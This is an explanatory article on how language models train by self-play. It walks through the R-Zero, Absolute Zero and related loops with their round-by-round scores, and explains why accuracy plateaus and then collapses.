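# Plateaus and collapse when language models train by self-play

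## How a language model trains on problems it sets itself

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often then improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checking procedure scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's numerical weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People usually supply the problems. In a self-play loop, the model also writes the problems, trains on its own attempts to solve them, and repeats the process with the updated weights. "Self-play" can also mean training against copies of the model, which is the term's older sense in games such as Go. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the term for both.

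Self-play is attractive because human material is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that, on current trends, developers would be training on about as much text as the whole public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Problems with reliable answers are even scarcer, and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model stronger than people might learn little from problems that people can set.

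### One round of the loop

The loop has three roles. The proposer (called the Challenger, Questioner or Conjecturer in some papers) writes a problem. The solver answers it, and researchers measure the solver's ability. The verifier checks whether the answer is right. It may be a Python interpreter, a proof checker, a vote among the solver's own answers or a model acting as judge. These methods differ greatly in what they guarantee. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, whereas a vote only identifies the most common answer, which may be wrong. The proposer and solver are often the same model given different instructions, so training it in one role also changes its behavior in the other.

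*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence for a simple task, predicting what a short program will print. The proposer writes a Python function and an input for it, such as a function that adds up the odd numbers in a list, and the list 3, 4, 7. An interpreter runs the function and records the true output, 10. A task filter then decides whether the problem may enter the training pool. In the paper's strict setting, the filter admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. The solver sees the function and the list but not the output, and writes 16 answers, each of which receives a reward. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, which is the share of the solver's sampled answers to that problem that the verifier accepts. The training program then adjusts the weights for both roles, and the updated model writes the next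 problems.

One such cycle of proposing, solving and updating is a round. In many systems a round contains a large number of training steps (single adjustments of the weights), because the proposer first trains for a while against a frozen solver and the solver then trains on a fixed batch of the proposer's problems. Other systems, including that of Pu and colleagues, propose and solve within every step, and their progress is measured in steps. A loop is closed if it receives no problems, documents or labels from outside once it has started. A loop that uses an interpreter can still be closed, because the interpreter only runs programs that the model wrote.

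The problems should get harder as training goes on because the proposer's reward depends on the solver's current ability. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a loop for training search agents, simple questions earn the proposer less as the solver improves, which pushes the proposer toward questions that take more steps to answer. These harder questions are meant to keep the solver learning. Whether a proposer keeps producing them in practice has to be tested.

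### Learning from a group of answers

Many of these systems adjust the weights with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Reinforcement learning needs a baseline, some estimate of how well the model would ordinarily do on a problem, so that it can tell a good answer from an average one. An earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to supply that estimate. GRPO does without the second model. The solver writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. If the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

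Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The training program makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits the size of each update.

If the verifier accepts two of four answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the verifier accepts only one answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average falls to 0.25. The correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a correct answer affects the model's training more when correct answers are rare.

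If all four answers are correct, each scores 1, the average is 1, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also zero if all four answers are wrong. In both cases the problem does not change the weights, whatever the answers contain, so problems that the solver always solves or never solves are useless for training.

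Less extreme problems can also be wasted. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of 16, this almost never happens at p = 0.5, but it happens about 19% of the time at p = 0.1 and 85% of the time at p = 0.01. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that at a 10% success rate, the solver must write about ten answers, on average, to get both a success and a failure.

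A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. In the experiments behind *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the share of problems that the model solved on every attempt kept growing during training, so fewer problems in each batch had any effect. DAPO discards problems with a solve rate of 0 or 1 and draws replacements until the batch is full. Adding this step to the other techniques raised the score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. This can be wasteful; one run in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) filtered out 60.7% of its groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that discarding problems also limits training to those of middling difficulty and excludes hard ones just beyond the model's current ability. Another way to address the shortage is to have a proposer write new problems in the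 useful range when the old ones have left it.

### Absolute Zero, a loop that runs code

The system of Zhao and colleagues is the template for loops with a code-based check. One model both proposes and solves the problems. Each problem is built from a program, an input and the resulting output, and the system hides one of these three parts to create three kinds of task.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python confirms the answer |
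|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and an input | The output | Compares the predicted value with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and an output | An input | Runs the program on the proposed input; any input that gives the right output counts |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, and a short description | A program | Runs the new program on all the pairs, including the hidden half |

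For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. The proposer never has to supply the answer to its own problem, which removes one source of error. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description.

To pass the task filter, a program must run without error and return something, use no barred modules (such as those for random numbers or the date), and give the same output on two separate runs. Two matching runs do not prove that a program will always behave the same way, but Zhao and colleagues used only two to limit computation. Tasks that pass go into a store. When the model proposes a new deduction or abduction task, its prompt includes six old ones and an instruction to write something different. The store began with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the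 model wrote the rest of the starting set before training.

To reward the proposer, the system lets the solver try each new problem eight times and measures the solve rate, s. The reward is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. A problem solved once earns 0.875, one solved four times earns 0.5, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still get right at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. A problem solved once by a lucky guess also earns the proposer the maximum. The system also penalizes badly formed proposals and answers.

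In Absolute Zero, the solver writes one training answer per problem, rather than a group of answers as in GRPO. The system compares the answer's reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, keeping six averages in all. A problem that the solver can always solve may still change the weights, because its reward of 1 is above that average. Absolute Zero instead treats such problems as worthless when it rewards the proposer.

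The method works, at least over the 500 training steps of these runs. Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, and raised its average over coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the loop contained no mathematics problems as such. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the proposer learning to set better problems. On the general-purpose version of the same model, the full loop raised the average from 39.8 to 46.8, and a version without training for the proposer role still reached 45.4. Most of that gain therefore came from practice on checkable problems rather than from the reward meant to keep them difficult.

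### Loops that vote, and self-play without new problems

Python cannot check the answers to most questions in ordinary language. A common substitute is to have the solver answer each question several times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label because nothing outside the model has confirmed it. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes R-Zero as working this way, while *J-Zero* (2026) adds a model as a judge.

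A majority vote can reinforce a wrong answer where a grounded reward, one that rests on an outside check, would not. Suppose the solver answers 12, 12, 12 and 15. The vote makes 12 the pseudo-label, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO gives each 12 an advantage of +0.58 and the 15 an advantage of −1.73. If 12 is right, a grounded reward would give the same advantages. If 15 is right, it would give −0.58 and +1.73, so the vote pushes the model equally hard in the wrong direction. Pu and colleagues also test a self-consistency reward, which scores each answer by the share of the group that gave it. Each 12 gets 0.75 and the 15 gets 0.25, and after normalization the advantages are the same as under the vote, so whether either reward pushes the model in the right direction depends on how often the majority is right.

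Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, belongs to the same family by name but has no proposer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, begin with a fixed set of prompts, each with a reference answer that stands for human writing. The current model writes its own answer to each prompt. A new version then trains to tell the two apart: relative to the old version, it must give more probability to the reference answer and less to the model's answer. The new version then takes over as the opponent, writes fresh answers to the prompts, and the procedure repeats. No new problems appear at any point, and the reference answers set the target. (In the experiment the "human" answers came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.)

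SPIN's gains shrank as training went on. Its average benchmark score rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations, with 2.66 points coming from the first, 1.32 from the second, and about one from the last two together. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the process stops changing the model only when the distribution of its answers matches that of the reference answers. They acknowledge that a fixed human target limits how well the model can perform. A loop with a proposer has no such target built in, so if it levels off, there must be another cause.

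### Measuring a plateau or a collapse

The solve rate is a poor guide to progress inside a self-play loop. It may stay the same because the proposer is setting harder problems as the solver improves, as intended, or because neither the problems' difficulty nor the solver's ability has changed. Researchers therefore test the solver on problems kept out of training, usually public benchmarks.

Researchers often report the result as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries. Two methods can rank differently at small and large k. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), which compares ways to train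 a small coding model, reports that one method scores higher than another at the smallest k (15.4% vs. 13.2%) but lower at the largest (55.2% vs. 56.7%). A gain at k = 1 can thus mean that the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, without being able to solve any new ones.

Policy entropy measures how varied the model's outputs are. If the model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural units); if it gives one of them 0.99, the entropy is 0.06. When entropy is near zero, the model almost always writes the same thing. In the first runs in *DAPO*, entropy fell quickly, until some groups contained nearly identical answers. Part of the cause was the limit on each update, which under the usual setting lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012 but lets one at 0.9 approach certainty. Identical answers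 earn identical rewards, so low entropy again leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

In a plateau, held-out performance stops rising although training continues. This wastes computing time but leaves the model no worse than it was. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report an example from a related method, self-training on pseudo-labels. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 in three iterations, but further iterations brought marginal or negative gains. In Absolute Zero, the 3-billion-parameter model seems to level off after about 200 steps on tests close to its training tasks, while the larger models keep improving.

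A collapse in accuracy is a fall well below the peak. When Pu and colleagues switched off their task filter, the solver's accuracy at predicting program outputs dropped from 0.14 before training to below 0.01. The problems themselves can also collapse, when the proposer produces only a few degenerate types, and Yu and colleagues warn that this may happen while benchmark scores still look healthy. Detecting a loss of variety therefore requires examining the problems directly, for instance with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set effectively contains. Before any self-play training, Yu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-V4 write 1,000 queries without any examples to start from, and the score was 12.

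## R-Zero: one training loop followed round by round

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models in mathematics with a loop that used votes to decide which answers to treat as correct, and they kept it running until it made the models worse. The loop was closed, with no interpreter or proof checker. They report a score for each round and estimate how many of the votes were right, so readers can compare the rise and fall in scores with the accuracy of the votes.

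R-Zero begins with two copies of the same model, one as the proposer and the other as the solver. Unlike in Absolute Zero, the two roles don't share weights during training.

### How a round works

The proposer trains first, for up to five steps, while the solver's weights stay fixed. The proposer always gets the same prompt, which is to write and answer a new competition problem, from any field of mathematics, that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Unlike Absolute Zero's proposer, R-Zero's sees none of its earlier problems. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer, rather than the proposer's answer, becomes the pseudo-label.

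Let p be the share of the ten answers that match the pseudo-label. The proposer's reward for difficulty is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The reward is 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven agree, and 0 if all ten agree. If the solver gives ten different answers, p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. R-Zero therefore gives its highest reward when half the answers agree, whereas Absolute Zero most rewards the hardest solvable problems.

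A proposer could earn this reward repeatedly with one good question, so R-Zero subtracts a penalty for repetition. The training program compares every pair of questions in a batch using BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many words and short phrases two texts have in common, and groups similar questions into clusters. The penalty for a question is its cluster's share of the batch. Suppose six of the ten answers agree, so that p is 0.6 and the difficulty reward is 0.8. If the question's cluster holds a quarter of the batch, the penalty is 0.25 and the reward falls to 0.55. The total cannot go below zero, and a badly formatted question earns nothing. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *R-Diverse* that the penalty covers only the current batch and only the wording, so the proposer can return to last round's questions or reword the same puzzle without being penalized.

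Next, the proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions with its weights fixed. The solver again answers each one ten times. A question enters the solver's training set only if between three and seven of the answers match the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on this set with GRPO for up to 15 steps, writing five new answers per question and earning a reward for each one that matches the pseudo-label. A full round therefore takes about 20 steps, and four rounds take about 80, compared with 500 in the Absolute Zero runs, though the amount of training per step differs between the two systems.

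### Why aim for an even split

Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a mathematical result about how much the solver can still learn from a question. They measure this as the gap between the solver's present behavior and the best possible behavior (formally, a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are). If p is the probability that the solver succeeds, the gap is at least

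p(1 − p) / 2β²,

where β is a constant that sets how strongly training favors varied outputs. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, so the guaranteed minimum is largest for an even split. It is only a minimum, however. A question that the solver rarely answers correctly may have more to teach than the formula guarantees.

A more serious gap between the formula and the loop is in how p is measured. In the formula, p is the chance of being right. R-Zero cannot measure that, so it uses the share of answers that agree with each other. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, but the solver answers 8 five times and gives five other wrong answers. A grounded reward would score every answer 0, so the question would not change the weights. R-Zero instead gives the proposer the full difficulty reward, and the question enters training with 8 as its label. An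 ambiguous question can easily produce the same pattern, since different readings lead to different answers.

The task filter involves a similar compromise. Huang and colleagues point out that when very few answers agree, the question is often ambiguous or badly posed, so the lower limit of three also removes some bad labels. The upper limit of seven removes the questions on which the solver's answers agree most. These questions would teach the solver very little under GRPO, but they are usually the ones on which a vote is most reliable. The solver therefore has to learn from questions whose labels are shaky.

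### Three rounds of improvement

Huang and colleagues tested the loop on two Qwen3 models and two OctoThinker models, which are derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME. In the column headed "untrained proposer", the solver learned from questions written by a proposer that had not been trained for its role.

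| Model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 44.36 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 51.87 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

All four models improved in every round, but most of the gain usually came in round one. The 4B Qwen model (B stands for billion parameters) gained 5.48 points in round one, 0.38 in round two and 0.63 in round three. The 8B Qwen model made about three-quarters of its total gain in round one. Only OctoThinker-3B gained as much in round three as in round one. If a proposer that adapts to the solver were the main source of progress, the later rounds should contribute more, because the proposer has little adapting to do in round one.

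In the first round, training the proposer added 3.70 points for the 4B Qwen model compared with using questions from an untrained proposer, 1.52 points for the 8B model, and only 0.25 for OctoThinker-3B. For the 4B model, this was about two-thirds of the first-round gain, a much larger share than in Absolute Zero.

Results also varied widely between tests. Over three rounds the 4B Qwen model rose from 45.70 to 57.27 on AMC, an American school competition, and from 38.24 to 52.94 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, one of the hardest tests, it rose from 6.15 to 9.17 after round one, then fell to 4.27 in round two and stayed there in round three. It finished below its starting score on that test even though its average was still rising. AIME is a small test, and a change of a few points may be no more than one or two questions, but Huang and colleagues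 cite losses on difficult benchmarks as their reason for running the loop for longer.

Practice on mathematics also raised scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The 4B Qwen model's average on these went from 26.34 to 31.15, a gain of 4.81 points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.54, but 4.81 is the better measure of what the model gained outside mathematics. The 7.54 seems to be the difference between two overall scores, 27.10 and 34.64, that Li and colleagues list for the same model. Those averages include mathematics and use a much lower starting score for one of the general tests.

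Some of the general gains may have little to do with self-play. OctoThinker-8B rose from 11.70 to 21.30 on these tests with an untrained proposer, and only to 23.00 with the full loop. Its low starting score may partly reflect a failure to give answers in the expected form, which almost any practice at answering questions could correct.

Huang and colleagues removed parts of the loop one at a time to find out which ones matter, testing the 4B model after one round. Without the repetition penalty, its mathematics score dropped from 48.06 to 45.76. Without the task filter, its mathematics score dropped only to 47.35, but its general average fell from 30.41 to 24.26, below the model's score before any training.

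R-Zero also helped when labeled data was available. The team trained the 4B model on a standard set of mathematics problems with known answers, either directly or after running R-Zero. The model that went through R-Zero first scored 2.35 points higher. A loop that eventually stalls may still be worth running for a few rounds before training on labeled data.

### The fourth round

Huang and colleagues then ran further rounds on models of three sizes. The table below shows results for the 4B model. The last two columns give the share of pseudo-labels that were correct, according to Google's Gemini and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team used GPT-4o only for the first three rounds.

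| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels (Gemini) | Correct labels (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | | |
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 79% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 69% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 63% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | |

The peak is 49.12 here and 49.07 in the paper's main results, a negligible difference. The drop in round four is 2.60 points, several times the size of the gains in rounds two and three. It left the model worse than after a single round, though still almost four points better than before training. Huang and colleagues call this a collapse, but it is mild compared with Pu and colleagues' unfiltered run. A developer who had kept the weights from round three would have lost only the time and compute used for the extra round.

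Smaller models peaked sooner. The 0.6B model peaked after round one and then declined, whereas the 4B model did not peak until round three. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger size delays the decline but does not prevent it. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on three models, the largest of them small by current standards. In their main experiment, they ran the 8B models for only three rounds, and both scored best in the last, so those runs don't show when the 8B models would peak. The timing can also vary for the same model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the 4B model for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, and accuracy peaked at round four.

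R-Zero's score also peaked earlier, after the first round, when Huang and colleagues used one model to both propose and solve problems. Training for one role may interfere with the other. Yet the larger Absolute Zero models kept improving with shared weights and Python as the verifier, so sharing may do more harm when nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that.

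### Harder questions and less reliable votes

The proposer's questions did seem to get harder each round. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. They then tested the round-one solver on all three sets. It scored 59% on the questions from round one, 53% on those from round two and 47% on those from round three.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The model from before training scored 48%, 52.5% and 44% on the same sets, so the second set was easier for it than the first. With 200 questions in each set, scores can vary by several points by chance. Scores would also fall if the questions were becoming more ambiguous, because the solver and GPT-4o would more often answer different interpretations of the same question.

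In rounds two and three, the current solver scored 51.5% and 50.5% on that round's questions. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposer was hitting its target of an even split, though the task filter partly guarantees such scores by admitting only questions on which 30% to 70% of the answers agree. The scores would not have warned a developer of the drop in the next round, since the difficulty of the questions still looked right in round three.

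The same experiment helps explain how a model can learn from its own votes. On the questions from round one, the untrained model scored 48%, but its most frequent answer was right 79% of the time. A vote can do better than a single answer because wrong answers are often scattered. If five answers out of ten are correct and the other five all differ, a single answer has an even chance of being right, while the vote is certain to be right. Rewarding the solver for matching the vote then makes it give the correct answer more reliably. By round three, the solver that supplied the votes scored 45% on that round's questions and its votes were right 63% of the time, so the vote's lead had fallen from 31 points to 18.

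Estimates of how bad the labels became depend on which model judges them. In round three, GPT-4o judged 63% of the labels correct and Gemini judged 48.8% correct. The Gemini figures come from separate samples of 500 questions, so some difference is expected, but chance would not normally produce a gap of 14 points. Both judges can also be wrong. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake as the solver, it counts a wrong label as correct, and if it gets a question wrong that the solver got right, it counts a correct label as wrong. Some questions may have no right answer. Both judges found that the labels got worse in every round they checked, so the decline is fairly certain, but it is unclear whether most of the labels in the 4B model's best round were correct.

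### Are wrong labels to blame?

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, even though Gemini judged more than half of the labels in round four to be wrong, and each wrong label rewarded the solver for a mistake. If wrong labels were the main cause, they reason, models should start declining at about the same level of label accuracy. But the 0.6B model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8%.

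The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 70.6% figure comes from the 0.6B model's best round. The model got worse in the next round, when only 53.4% of its labels were correct. That is the figure to compare with the 48.8% at which the 4B model improved. The comparison is still evidence against a single threshold for all models, but the difference is less than five points, which is within the sampling error for two sets of 500 questions.

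Comparing the models within the same round gives a better argument for their view. In round two, 53.4% of the 0.6B model's labels were correct, compared with 55.2% for the 1.7B model and 56.2% for the 4B model. Although these shares were nearly equal, the smallest model declined and the largest improved slightly. Something besides the share of correct labels must therefore affect when a model starts to decline.

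Wrong labels could still be a major cause. Larger models may tolerate more of them, so wrong labels could explain every one of these declines even without a common threshold. Within each model, label accuracy also fell over the same rounds in which the number of updates grew and the solver moved further from its starting point. Any of these changes could explain the drop, and scores from those few rounds are not enough to separate their effects.

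Huang and colleagues suggest a different and possibly deeper cause. A model trained only on its own output may lose variety and exaggerate its existing biases, as other researchers have found when models train repeatedly on machine-written text. The label figures fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that small models train poorly on wrong answers.

The team titled this part of the paper "The Inevitability of Collapse", which is stronger than the runs support. At all three model sizes the team followed, the closed loop kept its questions at the intended difficulty and still made its solver worse. That doesn't establish that a much larger model, or a loop with a reliable verifier, would decline in the same way. Chengsong Huang, the paper's lead author, was more cautious in comments to VentureBeat, describing R-Zero as "a proof of concept" and long-term improvement without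 a plateau as "a significant hurdle". Testing whether the votes cause the decline would require running the same rounds with correct answers in place of the pseudo-labels and seeing whether the score still fell.

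## How often the rise and fall recurs across systems

Wang and colleagues trained the 4B Qwen3 model with six methods for 15 rounds each, and in every case accuracy rose, leveled off and then fell. This makes it less likely that R-Zero's decline comes from something peculiar to its design, such as the voting.

### Six methods over 15 rounds

The six were Absolute Zero, R-Zero, SPIN, R-Diverse, STaR and a basic loop the team wrote itself. R-Diverse is Li and colleagues' version of R-Zero, which tries to keep the questions varied. In STaR, the model repeatedly trains on whichever of its own worked solutions pass a filter. The basic loop neither selects questions nor shapes the proposer's reward. The scores below are percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems.

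| Method | Best round | Accuracy in best round | Accuracy in round 15 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 4 | 42.99 | 28.93 | 14.06 |
| STaR | 9 | 45.43 | 36.37 | 9.06 |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.55 | 37.41 | 10.14 |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.27 | 41.58 | 6.69 |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.74 | 44.32 | 4.42 |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.91 | 45.47 | 4.44 |

Choosing the best round afterward slightly overstates the peak, since the highest of 15 noisy scores is partly luck, but luck is unlikely to produce falls of this size in all six runs. Scores fell least with Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, which reward a proposer for setting problems of suitable difficulty. Training the proposer may therefore slow the decline, but these methods differ from the others in too many ways to be sure.

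The timing depends on who runs the method. R-Zero peaked in round nine here, but in round three when Huang and colleagues trained the same model. (Wang and colleagues at first describe the run that peaked in round four as R-Zero, but their appendices identify it as the basic loop and list R-Zero separately.)

The comparison has two limitations. The team gave the rival methods the same majority-vote verifier as its own method. If that included Absolute Zero, the system lost the Python check that distinguishes it, and its fall is weak evidence about loops that run code. The scores are also oddly low. In the paper's main results, the untrained model gets 67.96% on MATH, far above any peak in the table. Those results use the model's most likely answer rather than random samples, which explains some of the gap, but the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures. The table is more reliable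 for how scores rose and fell during each run than for how good the models were.

Scores also rose and then fell when the team changed the model or the task. Llama-3.1-8B peaked on MATH in round five at 45.16% and fell to 37.84% by round 15. The Qwen model, trained on short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, peaked in round six at 59.10% and fell to 51.70%.

### What the basic loop lost

At five points in the run of the basic loop, Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and counted how many different correct methods the model found.

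| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 73.8 | 2.704 |
| 3 | 42.30 | 74.6 | 2.736 |
| 4 (peak) | 42.99 | 75.4 | 2.643 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 68.6 | 2.087 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 55.6 | 1.412 |

Pass@8 fell too, by almost 20 points. The model failed all eight attempts on about a quarter of the problems at the peak, and on 44% of them by round 15. If it could still solve the same problems, only less often, pass@8 would have held fairly steady, and a user could have recovered most of the loss in pass@1 by sampling more answers.

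The two columns together show that most of the decline came from problems that the model stopped solving at all within eight tries. Among problems that it solved at least once, its average success rate was 57% at the peak (42.99 divided by 75.4) and 52% at the end. If that rate had stayed at 57%, pass@1 would still have dropped to about 31.7.

The correct solutions also became more alike. The number of distinct solutions would be expected to drop when fewer answers are correct, but the share of correct solutions that were distinct also fell. At the peak, the model wrote about 3.4 correct solutions per problem, of which 2.6 were distinct. By round 15, it wrote 2.3, of which 1.4 were distinct.

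Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model training on its own most likely outputs. They sample at a temperature of 0.7, which favors common choices over rare ones (a temperature of 1 would leave the probabilities unchanged). Suppose a model uses one method for a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, the second method appears in only about 4% of samples. If the model learned to reproduce those samples exactly, the second method would appear in about 1% of the next round's samples. A correct but unusual method can therefore disappear without ever earning a bad reward. This explanation fits training that imitates samples better than it fits GRPO, which also depends on whether each answer is right.

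Wrong pseudo-labels, a possible cause of R-Zero's decline, cannot explain this decline, because the basic loop compared answers with known correct ones. The paper doesn't explain how there could be known answers to problems the model had just written, so the loop may have relied on problems from MATH. That would make it a less typical self-play loop, but the result would still show that a model can get worse over many rounds even when its labels are right.

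### A warning signal in the generated text

Accuracy on held-out problems shows a decline only after it has started, and measuring accuracy requires problems with known answers. Wang and colleagues looked for an earlier sign in the text the loop generates. They proposed that the model has little left to learn from a round if its text is easy to predict from the text of the previous round.

After each round, they train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. The cost of a text is the average, over its tokens, of −log(the probability that the small model gave to the token), so surprising text costs more. The information gain of round t is

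Cₜ = (average cost of round t's text) − (average cost of round t − 1's text),

where the small model has trained only on round t − 1. If last round's text costs 1.20 per token and the new text costs 1.50, the gain is 0.30. The alarm level is a tenth of the first round's gain. With a first gain of 0.30, the alarm would go off when the gain fell below 0.03, and the rule would end training after two such rounds in a row.

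If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain has an exact interpretation:

Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + [H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁)].

Here pₜ is the distribution of text in round t. The KL divergence measures how much the new text differs from the old, and H is entropy, so the second term is the change in variety. The gain rises with new material and falls with a loss of variety.

A gain of zero can therefore mean that the new round resembles the last one, or that it is different but narrower. Suppose last round's problems were half algebra and half geometry, the new ones are 90% algebra, and only the subject matters. The small model gives each subject a probability of 0.5, so the two rounds are equally hard to predict and the gain is zero. In the formula, the divergence is 0.37 and the change in entropy is −0.37. Whether the new round is similar or narrower, a developer has reason to stop.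 A positive gain is harder to interpret, because nonsense is also hard to predict.

In all six runs, the alarm went off one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The team then compared ways to choose which version of the model to keep, averaging results over the six methods.

| Version kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Round 15 | 39.01 |
| When the gain had stayed low for two rounds | 46.32 |
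| Best so far, once held-out accuracy had failed to improve for two rounds | 47.01 |
| Best version, chosen with hindsight | 47.15 |

Most of the benefit comes from stopping training at all. A developer with labeled problems would do slightly better by watching accuracy on them, so the alarm is mainly useful to developers who have none. The alarm tends to go off early, and for five of the six methods it stopped training before the best round.

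The team also overstates how early the warning came in the basic loop. The gain reached zero in round three, and the team dates the decline to round nine, six rounds later. But accuracy was already almost five points below its peak in round eight.

The signal held up in several checks. Replacing Pythia with a different small model, OPT-125M, triggered the alarm in the same round. With only a quarter of each round's text, 78% of resampled trials still stopped in the same round as with the full data. But when training switched from mathematics to programming, the alarm came too late, two rounds after the peak, unless the team retrained the small model on the new task. Several more familiar measures, including policy entropy and reward variance, fluctuated during the basic loop's run without giving a clear warning.

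Wang and colleagues built a method called ATRI that uses the signal to decide when to stop the loop and gives more weight to samples that are surprising to the small model. Without the stopping rule or the weighting, the 4B model averaged 50.18 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The stopping rule alone raised the average to 52.49, and adding the weighting raised it to 53.55. After the loop stopped, training on selected problems from outside collections added another 2.12 points.

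### The same fall on fixed problems

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found a steeper collapse in training that had no proposer and no votes. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on existing programming problems, and a program checked each answer by running it. In one run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200.

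Most of the experiments used REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. Unlike GRPO, this version makes correct answers more likely without first comparing them with the group's average. Lin did ten 20-step runs, each starting where the last had ended, and repeated the whole series with five random seeds. The 7B model finished at 11.8% on average and the 3B model at 4.9%.

A common safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. Lin compared no penalty, a fixed penalty and one that grew from run to run, using chains of three 50-step runs with the 7B model. In the first run, success reached 100% at some point under all three settings, but ended at 6% without a penalty, 7% with the fixed penalty and 0% with the growing one. In the second run, the model without a penalty finished at 75%, while the others finished at 10% or less. Lin's explanation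 is that the penalty tied each later run to the damaged model from the previous run.

GRPO raised the final result of the 7B chains from 11.8% to 20.7%, but within each 20-step run the model still ended about 17 points below its peak. Returning to the best version after each run and shortening the next run brought REINFORCE to 22.2% over three seeds. Combining this rule with GRPO gave only 17.0%, because one of the three chains collapsed in its last run.

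The damage also persisted. When Lin restarted training from the model at step 50 of the long run, it was at 81% after another 20 steps, but a restart from the model at step 150 ended at zero. A developer who keeps only the latest weights may therefore be unable to recover the lost ability quickly through more training.

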